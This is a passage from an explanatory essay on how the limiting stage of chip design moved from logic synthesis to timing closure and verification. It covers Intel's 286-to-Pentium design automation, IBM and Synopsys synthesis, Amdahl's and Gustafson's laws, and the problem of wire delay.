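# How the limiting stage of chip design moved from logic synthesis to timing closure, verification, power and software

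## The stages of chip design and what it means for one of them to be the limit

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires between them. The largest chips hold billions of transistors, far more than anyone could draw by hand, so engineers design them with electronic design automation (EDA), software that translates, arranges and checks a design. *VLSI Physical Design*, a textbook on chip layout (Kahng et al., 2022), traces the first EDA programs to the 1960s, when they did little more than convert drawings into tapes for a plotter. Tools have since taken over one stage after another, and each time a different stage has come to determine the finishing date or account for most of the cost. That stage is the limiting stage, which engineers call the bottleneck, and speeding up any other stage helps little.

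Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002), a trade-magazine history, describes each step of automation as solving one problem and creating others. It doesn't settle why the limiting stage changed. The tools may have caused the change, but over the same years chips grew, wires shrank and customers asked for more. The answer matters outside the chip industry because some models of automated AI research use the same arithmetic of limiting stages.

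### From specification to working chip

Architects begin with a specification of the functions the chip must perform, its speed, its power budget and its size. They divide the chip into blocks and decide how data travels between them. Suppose one block must add two 32-bit numbers and have the sum ready by the next tick of the clock, the electrical pulse that synchronizes the parts of the chip.

Designers then write a register-transfer level (RTL) description of the block, specifying what data moves between registers (the chip's small storage elements) in each clock cycle. The adder takes a line or two. RTL looks like program code, but its lines describe circuits that all work at once. Immidisetty and Turakhia (2026) interviewed teachers and students of chip design in *Reasoning Across Scales*, and one assistant professor contrasted gates, which act independently, with program instructions,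 which run one after another.

In logic synthesis, a tool turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It maps the gates to standard cells, which are ready-made gate layouts of uniform height. An adder, for example, can be built in several ways, some small and slow, others large and fast, and the tool chooses among them according to the targets the engineer sets. The engineer then reads the tool's reports and rewrites the RTL where the results fall short. Some RTL fails at this stage, and *VeriLadder* (2026), a system for building datasets of hardware code, drops any design that does not synthesize into at least one standard cell.

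Placement and routing turn the netlist into a physical layout. *OpenLayout* (2026), a platform for testing layout tools, divides this work into five steps. In floorplanning, engineers decide where the large blocks and the pins go. Power planning adds the grid of wires that supplies current to the cells. Placement finds a legal position for every cell. Clock-tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock to all registers at nearly the same time, and routing draws the remaining wires across several layers of metal. Software does nearly all the drawing, while engineers choose the floorplan and fix the problems the tools leave.

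Every signal takes time to pass through gates and wires. A static timing analysis tool adds up these delays along each path from one register to the next, without simulating the chip. The slowest path limits the clock frequency. If an adder's sum arrives late, the engineer can use stronger cells, move cells closer together or go back and change the RTL. Timing closure means repeating such fixes until every path meets the clock period with the real wires in place.

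A chip can meet its clock period and still compute the wrong thing. Functional verification looks for such faults before the chip is manufactured. Verification engineers write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated design and compare the outputs with what the specification requires. For the adder, they would try sums too large for 32 bits, or a reset in the middle of an addition. For some properties they use formal tools, which prove that a stated rule always holds under stated assumptions. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation*, a survey by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), treats verification as an activity that accompanies every stage from specification to the end.

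*Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes how students test their chip designs in courses at five European universities. Students simulate their own blocks, then the whole chip with software running on its processor, because blocks that pass their own simulations can still fail together. They also load the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic can be rewired after manufacture, to see whether it boots and works with real peripherals.

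Before manufacture, engineers run sign-off checks to confirm that the layout obeys the factory's geometric rules, matches the netlist and meets its timing requirements. They then send the final layout file to the factory, a step called tapeout. When the chips come back, the team checks power, clock and reset first and then runs test software. A serious fault at this point can force a respin, which means manufacturing the chip again.

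A finished chip does little without embedded software, which is the firmware, drivers and low-level programs that make its parts usable. Programmers can start writing it before the silicon arrives by using simulators and FPGAs. Pezzarossa and colleagues found that test firmware, circuit boards and access to signals all needed attention before tapeout. Their shared chip ran its pins at a low voltage, for example, so the test board needed extra parts to connect it to ordinary 3.3-volt devices.

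### Where the work loops back

Immidisetty and Turakhia list the stages in order but warn that design "is not a one-way progression". Placement and routing change the timing, and a late optimization can reopen a decision made months earlier. A stronger cell shortens one delay but uses more power and area. Moving a wire out of a crowded region may slow a signal elsewhere.

Engineers repeat placement and routing many times. *VeriLoC* (2025), a project that predicts hardware quality from source code, attributes this repetition to each tool's limited information about the stages before and after it. For late repairs, engineers use an engineering change order, an edit to a nearly finished design that disturbs the layout as little as possible. According to Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), even a one-line change to a control signal that feeds many gates may disrupt placement and timing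 over a large area.

Wu and colleagues sort the remedies into two groups. Some tools predict the results of a later stage, so that a designer can see a likely timing problem while still writing RTL. Others merge stages, such as a synthesis tool that also roughly places the cells. Predictions can be wrong, though, and merging stages makes it harder to replace the tool for just one of them.

The loops also make it hard to tell which stage is responsible for the time spent. If a poor choice in the RTL forces five extra rounds of routing, the hours count as layout time, though either a better layout tool or a better RTL choice would reduce them.

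### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that computers with many processors would disappoint. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs did housekeeping on data, and this work seemed to have to run in sequence. Special-purpose machines might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. Even with a separate processor for the housekeeping, he put the ceiling at five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name came later:

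S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, s is the factor by which that part speeds up, and S is the speedup of the whole job. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). Wang applies the formula to a change in a hardware design. If writing the code takes 20% of the time and an AI system does it 20 times faster, the whole change gets done 1.235 times faster. Even an infinitely fast system would raise that to only 1.25 times. Wang stresses that the 20% is an illustration, not a measurement.

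Two decades after Amdahl, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Three scientific programs there had sequential parts of 0.4 to 0.8%, for which the formula allows a speedup of 250 at most. The measured speedups lay between 1,016 and 1,021. The programs had not broken the arithmetic. Gustafson's point was that people with a faster machine rarely run the old problem in less time. They run a larger problem in the same time, with a finer grid or more steps. The speedup is then

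S = (1 − p′) + p′ × s

where p′ is the share of time that the accelerated part takes on the fast machine. This grows in a straight line with s and has no ceiling.

Amdahl's formula gives the time saved on a fixed job, and Gustafson's gives the size of job that fits into a fixed time. Chip companies have mostly behaved like Gustafson's scientists and used the gains from better tools to design larger chips. But his result also depends on the fact that loading the program, starting up and reading data took no longer when the problem grew. If the slow part grows too, larger jobs get around Amdahl's limit only partly, if at all. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report, describes a related difficulty, that in many scientific problems the amount of work rises faster than the size of the problem.

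### An invented project

In this invented example, a chip project takes 100 units of time. Its stages run one after another, with 40 units for logic (writing RTL and turning it into gates), 30 for layout, 20 for verification and 10 for everything else. The company first buys a tool that makes logic ten times faster, then one that makes layout ten times faster. With both tools, it starts a chip four times larger.

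| Stage | At the start | Logic 10× faster | Layout 10× faster too | Same tools, chip 4× larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 40 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Layout | 30 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Verification | 20 | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 37 | 198 |
| Largest stage | Logic, 40% | Layout, 47% | Verification, 54% | Verification, 81% |

The logic tool saves 36 units, which speeds up the whole design by a factor of 1.56. Making logic instantaneous would save only 4 more, so the company now has more to gain from improving layout. With the layout tool, the total falls to 37 units, and verification, which hasn't been improved, takes more than half of that.

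The last column assumes that logic and layout grow in proportion to the chip and that "other" stays fixed. It also assumes that verification grows as size to the power 1.5, because each new block has to work with the blocks already there. For a chip four times the size, verification therefore grows eightfold, from 20 units to 160. The exponent is invented, like the other figures, and verification in a real project might grow more slowly or much faster.

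Without the two tools, the larger chip would have taken 450 units to design, so the tools made its design 2.3 times faster, compared with 2.7 times for the small chip. If verification had stayed at 20 units regardless of chip size, as program loading did at Sandia, the speedup on the larger chip would have been more than fivefold.

### Why a limit moves

A stage may become the limit because the other stages have become faster. In the middle columns of the table, verification takes 20 units throughout and becomes the limit only because automation shortened logic and layout.

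The work in the stage may have grown. The tools stay the same between the last two columns, but verification goes from 20 units to 160 because the chip is larger.

The limiting stage may have changed because customers or physical effects added a new requirement. Suppose the buyer of the small chip, which takes 37 units, now wants firmware and drivers delivered with it, and these take 40 units to write. The total rises to 77 and software is 52% of it, although no tool has improved and the chip has no more gates. Physical effects can change the limit in the same way when wires become so thin that their delays start to matter, and engineers must make repairs that older chips did not need.

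Percentages alone are not enough to separate these causes. In the invented case, verification's share rises from 20% to 54% while its hours stay the same, then from 54% to 81% as its hours increase eightfold. Working out what automation contributed requires knowing the hours and, ideally, how many hours the larger chip would have taken with the old tools. Here, growth alone would have raised verification from 20% to 36% of the total, the same share as logic. The new tools alone raised it to 54%, and the two together raised it to 81%.

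The effects of chip growth and automation are hard to separate because one can cause the other. A company facing 450 units of work might never have started the larger chip, in which case faster tools also indirectly caused the extra verification work. But manufacturing has increased the number of available transistors on its own schedule. Kahng et al. put the growth in transistors per chip at about 41% a year and the growth in transistors per designer-year at about 21%. At those rates, a chip that uses every available transistor needs some 17% more designer-years each year, unless the designers reuse old blocks. This suggests that advances in manufacturing drove improvements in the tools more than the reverse. The rates are rough trends, though, and a transistor in a memory takes far less design work than one in a processor's control logic.

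### Effort, cost and the critical path

The invented project runs its stages in sequence, so a stage's share of the work is also its share of the schedule. Real teams overlap their stages. Suppose layout and verification start on the same day, and three engineers need ten weeks for layout while ten engineers need eight weeks for verification. Verification then accounts for 80 of the 110 engineer-weeks, or 73% of the effort, but layout determines when the chip goes to the factory. Doubling the verification team's speed would save the company money but would not get the chip to the factory sooner.

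Project managers call the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another the critical path. (Circuit designers use the same phrase for the slowest signal path on a chip.) A stage's share of effort is its share of the engineers' hours. Its share of cost also includes spending on things other than engineers' time, such as tool licenses, computers for simulation and manufacturing. Neither figure shows whether the rest of the project was waiting for that stage. Wang points out that a faster AI system for writing hardware code does not shorten the schedule if the old system's output was already waiting for review or for a turn on a tool.

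Industry surveys mostly ask about effort. Siemens' *Part 4*, an article on a 2010 survey of chip projects, complains that many papers open by putting verification at 70 percent of project effort, a figure for which its writer knew no reliable source. The survey used two substitutes for effort, the share of total project time and the peak number of engineers. Foster (2013), chief verification scientist at Siemens's software business, analyzed the next survey and still found effort difficult to quantify. Verification's share of project time also depends on reuse, since projects that spend very little time on it typically include many blocks that someone has already verified, according to Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2022 survey. The latest edition, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), puts verification at roughly half of project time and cautions against reading its results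 as independent causal claims.

A manager can answer such questions from timesheets, a budget and a staff list. But finding the critical path requires a record of when each task began and ended and what it was waiting for, so Wang wants anyone measuring a hardware team's speed to keep timestamps and dependencies instead of adding up tool running times.

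## Intel from the 286 to the Pentium: logic synthesis and the work it left behind

The evidence on how Intel designed its processors in the 1980s consists mostly of memories. In *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues recount how the company automated its design work between the 286, released in 1982, and the Pentium of 1993. All four authors took part. Patrick Gelsinger worked on the 386 and then managed the design of the 486, and Gadi Singer ran design automation for the Pentium. The four give almost no figures for hours or staff, and warn readers to expect errors of recollection. They are also generous to the University of California, Berkeley, whose researchers supplied many of the tools, and call Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, the professor they dealt with most, by his first name throughout.

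A processor's datapath holds the registers and arithmetic units that store and process data, and it repeats much the same circuit for each bit. The control logic decides what the datapath does in each clock cycle and has no such repeating structure.

| Processor | Transistors | Control logic, RTL to gates | Control logic, layout | Datapath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 (1982) | 134,000 | Mostly by hand | Mostly by hand | By hand |
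| 386 (1985) | 275,000 | Schematics by hand, some logic simplified by software | Software | By hand |
| 486 (1989) | 1.2 million | Software | Software | By hand |
| Pentium (1993) | 3.1 million | Software | Software | By hand, later with automated aids |

Gelsinger and colleagues' transistor counts grow by factors of 2.1, 4.4 and 2.6 from one generation to the next, although they describe a fourfold rise each time. Some of the growth was memory, which takes little design work per transistor. The 386 had no cache (fast storage on the chip itself), the 486 had one of 8 kilobytes, and the Pentium had two of that size. At the usual six transistors per bit, the caches account for about 0.4 million transistors on the 486 and 0.8 million on the Pentium. Without the caches, the transistor count roughly tripled from the 386 to the 486 and again from the 486 to the Pentium.

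### Schematics by hand, layout by software

Designers of the 286 wrote its RTL in MainSail, a general-purpose programming language, and ran it as a simulation. Engineers then worked out the matching gates and transistors by hand and entered them into a computer as schematics. They simulated the schematics too and compared every signal with the RTL in every clock cycle. They had to make every design change in both versions. Software simplified the logic only for a handful of programmable logic arrays (PLAs), regular grids of transistors that compute logic functions.

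Schematics were the normal starting point elsewhere too. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Harvey Jones* (2009), Jones, who became the first president of the synthesis company Synopsys after this period, said that the chipmakers LSI Logic and VLSI Technology had automated processes for producing custom chips. He said their customers supplied schematics drawn on workstations from firms such as Daisy.

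Intel's first large step was to automate part of the 386's layout. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (Shirriff, 2024) compares Intel's papers with photographs of the chip. Intel had scheduled 50 person-years for the 386 and was falling behind when the team decided, fairly late, to let software lay out part of the control logic. The software placed and routed 2,254 gates in seven weeks.

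The team placed cells with TimberWolf, a program by a Berkeley graduate student. It moves cells at random and keeps the moves that bring connected cells closer together. It also accepts some worse moves, but fewer as the run goes on, so that it does not get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. Intel found no suitable commercial router in 1984 and wrote its own. Engineers then looked for signals that arrived too late, substituted stronger cells and routed again.

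Automated layout wasted space, and a chip that came out too large could not go into production. One engineer later said in an oral history of the project that managers would never have allowed the method if they had known how much depended on a student's program (Shirriff, 2023, *Examining the silicon dies of the Intel 386 processor*).

*Design And Test of the 80386* (Gelsinger, 1987), published two years after the chip came out, reported that the project finished early. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from layout software. The 2,254 gates held a little over 10,000 transistors, about 4% of the chip's total. Irregular logic takes far more work per transistor than a datapath that repeats its circuit 32 times, so the saving in labor was surely larger than 4%, but the team had also reused some of the 286's memory-protection blocks with few changes.

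The 386 design was finished early, but the first chips failed a test program that did nothing and then halted. Intel patched the manufacturing mask and began a long round of debugging. Some of the 386s it sold multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at certain temperatures and voltages, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Simulation had missed the fault, and the redesign contributed to a shortage of 386 chips in 1987 and 1988.

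### The steps from RTL to layout on the 486

Gelsinger and colleagues write that most of the 386's control logic went through a "synthesis tool chain", but engineers still entered the gates as schematics. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger* (2019), Gelsinger says that Intel's first real synthesis system came with the 486. The 486 borrowed much less from its predecessors than the 386 had, and it added a cache and a floating-point unit. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the old methods would have required a team much larger than the 100 or so people who eventually designed the chip. They doubted that Intel could afford, find, train and manage so many engineers.

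Intel built a system called RTL to Layout Synthesis (RLS) around MIS, an experimental program for simplifying logic that Berkeley graduate students were still writing. In 1986 Gene Hill, who directed microprocessor development, considered running a conservative plan in parallel but decided against it. He gave 15 of his open positions to the group that built the tools. Gary Gannot, an Intel engineer, spent two years with the Berkeley team and regularly sent new versions of MIS to Intel's programmers in Haifa.

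RLS first compiled the RTL into data structures for the later steps. It then separated the storage elements from the combinational blocks between them. A combinational block's outputs depend only on its present inputs, so the software can treat the block as a set of Boolean equations and rewrite them in any way that keeps the outputs the same.

MIS did the rewriting. Take two outputs, writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition:

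x = ac + ad + bc + bd

y = ae + be + f

Built as written from two-input gates, the two equations need 11 gates. Both contain a + b, so if one gate computes t = a + b, then x = t(c + d) and y = te + f, and the total falls to 5. Berkeley's earlier program, Espresso, kept every equation as a plain sum of products, which is the form a PLA needs. MIS could put several layers of gates between input and output and share results such as t. However, the gate for t switches more slowly when shared because it has to drive two other gates.

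MIS produced a network of generic NAND gates. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1, and any logic function can be built from NAND gates alone.) Library mapping, for which Berkeley wrote the software at Intel's request, then replaced these gates with cells that Intel could manufacture. A single cell can often replace several generic gates. Shirriff found about 70 types of cell on the 386, including one that combines AND and NOR, and many came in several strengths.

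RLS then joined the mapped blocks with the storage elements to form a netlist and passed it to the layout tools. TimberWolf's method again guided placement, and Intel's own programs arranged the rows, drew the wires and assembled the blocks into a chip. Other software estimated the delays and resized the gates.

Intel used RLS only for control logic. Engineers still laid out the datapath by hand because they could make it denser and faster that way. Gelsinger and colleagues claim that no earlier microprocessor project of this importance had used software to go from RTL to layout, but they acknowledge similar synthesis projects at other companies in the same decade.

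### CMOS, a hardware language and the quarrel over cells

The authors attribute the success of RLS to the combination of CMOS circuits, a hardware language and synthesis, and insist that none of the three would have been enough alone.

Intel's processors before the 386 used NMOS, a technology in which a gate worked properly only if its transistors had the right relative strengths. Every gate in a schematic therefore needed its own transistor sizes, and designers added tricks that no standard gate could represent. This is why Intel failed in the mid-1970s when it tried to simulate the 8086 as a network of ordinary gates. With the 386, Intel moved to CMOS, which builds gates from two complementary types of transistor. The output of a CMOS gate reaches the full voltage whatever the sizes of its transistors, so Intel could draw each type of gate once and reuse it as a cell, which made synthesis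 practical. Intel switched mainly because the power consumption of NMOS chips was rising almost exponentially, and CMOS gates draw very little current when they are not switching.

The language had to describe hardware unambiguously. People can read a MainSail program and infer which circuit its writer had in mind, but a synthesis tool needs fixed rules for what each construct means in gates. VHDL, then being developed for the whole industry, seemed hopelessly complex, so engineers from Israel, Oregon and California defined Intel's own language, iHDL, in a series of meetings in 1985 and 1986. Intel kept it until 2005.

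The 386 partly tests the claim about the three ingredients. It used CMOS and standard cells, and its layout benefited a great deal, but its engineers kept translating RTL into schematics because they had no language that software could synthesize from.

Getting project groups to agree on a common cell library was one of the most political assignments at Intel, according to Gelsinger and colleagues. Every group wanted some cells of its own, and designers who had spent years shaping individual transistors did not want to give up control over the details. The resistance was stronger at Intel than in much of the industry. Bell Labs had studied standard-cell layouts in the early 1970s, and VLSI Technology began selling standard-cell design commercially in 1982, as Electronic Design notes.

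The designers had a point about density, but compacting cells by hand could waste effort. When Intel moved the 386 to a finer manufacturing process, layout engineers compacted its standard-cell blocks. According to Shirriff, other, larger blocks set the chip's size, so the work left patches of empty silicon without making the chip smaller.

### The datapath holds up the Pentium

Don Alpert, the Pentium's architecture manager, told Thomsen in an interview for the podcast *Stay Forever* that he was the first engineer assigned to the project, in January 1989. He began by running benchmark programs on the 486's RTL to see, cycle by cycle, where a new design could gain speed. The Pentium could start more than one instruction at a time and multiply floating-point numbers at about 15 times the 486's rate.

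RLS handled the control logic, which Gelsinger and colleagues called "no longer a problem". The productivity bottleneck was now the datapath. Engineers still converted its RTL into schematics by hand, and turning those schematics into layout took too long.

This is the clearest case in Intel's history of the bottleneck moving to work that software had not automated. But automation was only part of the cause. Engineers had also drawn the datapaths of the 386 and 486 by hand, and the paper does not describe those as the bottleneck. It calls the Pentium's datapath much more complex, a result of the demand for speed. Without figures for the hours spent, it is hard to separate the effect of automation from that of the added complexity.

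Part of the remedy was to change the layout designers' habits. They already had a symbolic editor, which lets a designer place symbols for components and leaves the exact shapes to software, but they still drew wires and gates shape by shape. After some basic training, and with new automation tools for the editor, their productivity tripled within weeks. The paper concludes that working habits largely determine what a company gets out of a new tool. Since the training and the new tools arrived together, the tripling cannot be credited to either alone.

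Because the datapath was made by hand, engineers also had to check that each schematic behaved like its RTL. They wrote test inputs and simulated both versions, which took a lot of computer time and still missed bugs. Singer developed a method that automatically extracted the logic from a schematic and fed it, together with the original RTL, into the synthesis software. The software reduced both to a standard form and compared them mathematically. For the circuits between storage elements, engineers no longer had to write tests or run simulations to make this check.

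The difficulty of checking the full chip's RTL grew faster than the processor itself. Intel's checks did not catch a rare division error in the Pentium, which caused a business crisis. Signals also had to travel farther between units, so Intel could no longer treat a long wire as a single capacitance when it calculated delays.

### Checking came before synthesis

According to Gelsinger and colleagues, verification was typically the most painful problem at each level of design, so Intel tackled it first and turned to synthesis "much later". This order doesn't fit the explanation that synthesis turned verification into the limit by making design fast.

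In the 1970s Intel already had software for checking layouts that draftsmen drew by hand. In 1978 engineers wrote an RTL model of the 8087, a chip for floating-point arithmetic, by reading the schematics of the existing circuits and describing them in FORTRAN, so that they could debug the programs stored on the chip. RLS came about a decade later. On the 386, simulating the RTL took more computer time than any other task, and engineers were still drawing schematics.

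Intel's engineers no longer had to compare a circuit's RTL with its schematic themselves. Synthesis removed the schematic for control logic, and Singer's method automated the comparison for the datapath. Neither checked whether the RTL itself was correct. For that, Intel still relied on simulation, which used more than 80% of its design computing resources when the paper was written. The figure measures machine time, not engineers' effort or delay. Intel could also buy more computing capacity. It spread simulations across engineers' workstations around the world, using time-zone differences to find idle machines.

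### Synthesis at IBM and at Synopsys

IBM used logic synthesis in production several years before Intel, whose engineers still drew the 386's schematics by hand. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that IBM began developing its Logic Synthesis System in 1979 and first used it in production in 1982, on chips for mainframes. Its developers reasoned that since human designs weren't optimal, the program's output didn't have to be either, as long as it met the same requirements for speed, area and testability. The program therefore improved the logic through many small local changes, which avoided the enormous running times of methods that minimized everything at once.

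IBM's main checking tools arrived before synthesis or together with it. The 3081 mainframe was IBM's first product to rely on simulation for functional verification, and simulation found 84% of its logic errors before any hardware existed. The production use of a program that proved gates equivalent to their RTL also dates from 1982. Intel's account agrees on this order, which is the point that matters most. Both histories are by insiders, but they come from different companies with different products.

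Synthesis created a new problem for IBM, because a trivial change to the RTL would produce a completely different set of gates, which could spoil weeks of downstream tuning. IBM's second synthesis system, BooleDozer, begun in 1989, compared the old and new designs and protected the unchanged logic.

Most other companies got synthesis from a supplier. Aart de Geus recalls for the Design Automation Conference (DAC) that his team at General Electric presented a synthesis program, SOCRATES, around 1986, and that it later became Synopsys's Design Compiler. General Electric left the semiconductor business that year, and de Geus and his partners founded a company called Optimal Solutions (New Electronics, *Chip design's recycle cycle*). It took the name Synopsys a year later (Semiconductor Engineering, *Aart de Geus*). The company first appeared at DAC in 1988, with General Electric among its investors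 (EDACafe, 2013). Electronic Design dates the first Design Compiler to 1986, but that date probably refers to the General Electric program.

Commercial synthesis reached the market while Intel was finishing the 486. Gelsinger and colleagues present systems like theirs as the basis for the custom-chip industry's growth, and Berkeley did help many companies by giving its software away. But given the work at IBM and General Electric, Intel was probably not the only source. Intel later replaced some of its own tools with commercial ones, and from the Pentium on it mostly used a simpler clocking scheme that was easier to synthesize and that commercial tools supported.

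IBM also later came to rely less on automation. In the 1980s its mainframe designers used regular layouts and a highly automated system. In the 1990s competition in microprocessors pushed clock frequencies toward a gigahertz, and IBM's engineers went back to custom layout and unusual circuits to reach them. This required new tools for analyzing individual transistors. Even where engineers still used synthesis, its assumptions were failing. By the middle of the decade delay was shifting from the gates to the wires, whose lengths a synthesis tool could not know before placement, so the BooleDozer team began to combine synthesis with placement.

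## Timing closure: when wires became slower than gates

Every synthesis tool, not just IBM's, had to estimate the delay of wires that didn't exist yet, and these estimates got steadily worse during the 1990s. *Addressing the Timing Closure Problem by Integrating Logic Optimization and Placement* (Gosti, Khatri and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli) describes how engineers repeated synthesis and layout when the estimated delays disagreed with those computed from the layout. They continued until the figures matched, and the number of rounds grew as transistors shrank.

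### When counting gates was enough

A gate switches by charging or discharging the inputs of the gates it drives and the wire that leads to them. In the early 1980s the wire usually added little to this load, and its resistance hardly mattered. Engineers could estimate the delay of a path by adding up its gate delays, with an allowance for each gate's fan-out, the number of inputs it drives. The static timing program that IBM developed for its 3081 mainframe at first counted only the delays of logic blocks. According to Darringer and colleagues, IBM added wire delays later, as they grew.

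The chips were also small. The industry names its manufacturing processes after their feature size, roughly the smallest dimension a factory can print. At about 2 micrometers (µm), a whole chip held fewer than 50,000 gates, according to *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001). By 2001, a single synthesized block was that large.

Alpert, Chu and Villarrubia write in *The Coming of Age of Physical Synthesis* that a circuit's timing before placement used to mostly match its timing afterwards. Designers could therefore safely run synthesis and then layout as separate programs. Intel's engineers had already run into exceptions on the 386 and the Pentium.

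### Why long wires did not speed up

A wire's resistance and its capacitance both grow with its length. The signal has to charge the capacitance through the resistance, which takes about

t = ½ r c L²

where r and c are the resistance and capacitance per millimeter and L is the length. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the delay.

Suppose a new process shrinks every dimension by 30%. Gate delay falls by about 30%. A wire's cross-section halves, so its resistance per millimeter doubles, while its capacitance per millimeter hardly changes. A signal therefore takes twice as long to cross a wire of the same length, and the ratio of wire delay to gate delay almost triples. Ho and colleagues expected this ratio to about double per generation in practice, because manufacturers were making wires taller in proportion to their width, replacing aluminum with copper and improving the insulation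 between wires.

Much of a chip's wiring is less affected by this. A wire between two gates in the same block gets 30% shorter when the block shrinks, which cancels the higher resistance, so its delay stays about the same. Ho and colleagues projected that such wires would keep pace with gates down to a feature size of 0.05 µm under optimistic assumptions, but would fall behind by a factor of four between 0.18 and 0.035 µm under pessimistic ones. Wires that cross the whole chip don't get shorter, because designers fill the freed space with more blocks.

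Tall, narrow wires also made delay harder to predict. More than 70% of such a wire's capacitance can lie between it and its neighbors on the same layer. That part of the capacitance doubles if the neighbors switch in the opposite direction and almost disappears if they switch in the same direction. The delay therefore depends on which wires the router puts side by side and when each of them switches.

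### Repeaters

Designers can avoid the quadratic growth in wire delay by cutting a long wire into segments and putting a repeater, a gate that regenerates the signal, between segments. For example, if a signal takes 400 picoseconds (ps) to cross a wire without repeaters, it takes a sixteenth of that time, or 25 ps, to cross a quarter of the wire. Four such segments take 100 ps and three repeaters of 30 ps each add 90 ps, for a total of 190 ps.

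| Segments | Repeaters | Delay in the wire (ps) | Delay in the repeaters (ps) | Total (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 1 | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| 3 | 2 | 133 | 60 | 193 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 6 | 5 | 67 | 150 | 217 |

Total delay is lowest when each wire segment takes about as long as a repeater, a result that Ho and colleagues derive in general. The total barely changes between three and five segments, which helps because designers can seldom put a repeater exactly where the formula places it. A wire twice as long would take 1,600 ps without repeaters and 410 ps with seven, so with repeaters the delay grows roughly in proportion to length.

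Repeaters keep signal speed in long wires nearly constant from one process to the next, but gates and clocks get faster. Ho and colleagues measure gate speed by the delay of an inverter driving four copies of itself, about 90 ps at 0.18 µm. A clock cycle of 16 such delays lasts 1,440 ps, long enough for a signal to travel 26 millimeters at their wire delay of 55 ps per millimeter. At 0.035 µm, the cycle would last 280 ps and wire delay would be 80 ps per millimeter, so the signal would travel only 3.5 millimeters.

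Repeaters use silicon area and power. Long wires run in the top metal layers, so each repeater also needs connections down through every layer to the transistors and back up, and these get in the way of other wires. According to *Design Automation for Deepsubmicron*, by Otten, Camposano and Groeneveld, a signal crossing 10 millimeters of a 0.18 µm chip needs a repeater about every 2 millimeters. Each repeater has to be about 80 times as strong as the smallest cell, but conventional cell libraries only went up to 16 times.

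### Guessing the wires from the fan-out

Before layout, synthesis tools estimated wire capacitance with a wire-load model, a table that gives a typical value for each fan-out. Cell-library suppliers compiled these tables from past designs. If gates with a fan-out of three had usually driven wires of, say, 30 femtofarads (fF), the tool assumed 30 fF for every such gate.

The tables gave the median load, which was good enough for most wires. But the distribution of real wire loads has a long tail, and Ho and colleagues show that synthesis greatly underestimated the loads of the longer wires in a small 0.5 µm design. Since the slowest path limits the clock, a few bad estimates can make a block miss its target clock speed even when nearly all the others are right. A block of 50,000 gates has about 50,000 wires, one for each gate output, so a model that is right for 99% of them is wrong for about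 500.

In this invented example, a block must run at a clock period of 2,000 ps. Synthesis estimates its slowest path at 1,900 ps. After placement and routing, one wire on that path runs across the whole block and has a capacitance of 200 fF instead of the estimated 30 fF. Its driver is too weak for that load, so the path takes 2,150 ps.

The engineer replaces the driver with a cell four times as strong, which saves 190 ps. But the stronger cell has larger transistors and loads the gate before it four times as heavily, which adds 80 ps. The path now takes 2,040 ps. Strengthening the earlier gate as well brings it down to 1,980 ps, and the path passes. But the two larger cells no longer fit into their rows, so the placement tool moves their neighbors. This lengthens the wires of another path, whose delay rises from 1,950 ps to 2,060 ps.

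The engineer could instead rerun synthesis with the actual wire capacitances from the layout. The synthesis tool then chooses different gates, and the placement tool arranges them differently. Some of the capacitances belong to wires that no longer exist, and the new netlist has different long wires. Each round may reduce the number of timing failures or only replace them with others.

Otten and colleagues trace the trouble to the habit of giving the layout tools a fixed netlist. Choosing the right gates requires knowing the wire loads, which aren't known until a netlist has been laid out. Engineers usually handled this by repeating the steps or making changes by hand. In *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, Kahng reports that even wire-load models made for a particular block led to more iterations and sometimes to no convergence. DSM stands for deep submicron, meaning feature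 sizes well below 1 µm.

### Adjusting the old flow

Some early remedies kept synthesis and layout separate. *Using partitioning to help convergence in the standard cell design automation methodology* (1999) proposes identifying the unpredictable wires from the structure of the netlist and dividing the block so that those wires run between parts. Each part is small enough for an average gate to drive its longest internal wire, so a statistical model is adequate for the wires inside it. After arranging the parts on the chip, engineers synthesize the block again with accurate loads for the wires between them. This adds a round of floorplanning and synthesis.

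Timing-driven placement gave priority to the wires on slow paths without changing the gates themselves. Otten and colleagues call its convergence unstable, because shortening some wires lengthens others, and one of the longer wires may then set the clock period. In *ITOP*, a later study from IBM and Iowa State University, Viswanathan, Nam and colleagues found that giving critical wires more weight can improve timing but often increases total wire length and makes the chip harder to route.

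### Constant-delay synthesis

Constant-delay synthesis, also called gain-based synthesis, fixes the delay of each gate at the start and leaves its size open. The idea comes from a simple model of gate delay:

d = p + g × (C_load / C_in)

Here p and g are constants for each type of gate, C_load is the capacitance that the gate drives, and C_in is the gate's input capacitance, which grows with the gate's size. If a wire turns out to be long and the load doubles, the tool doubles the size of the gate, which keeps the ratio and therefore the delay the same.

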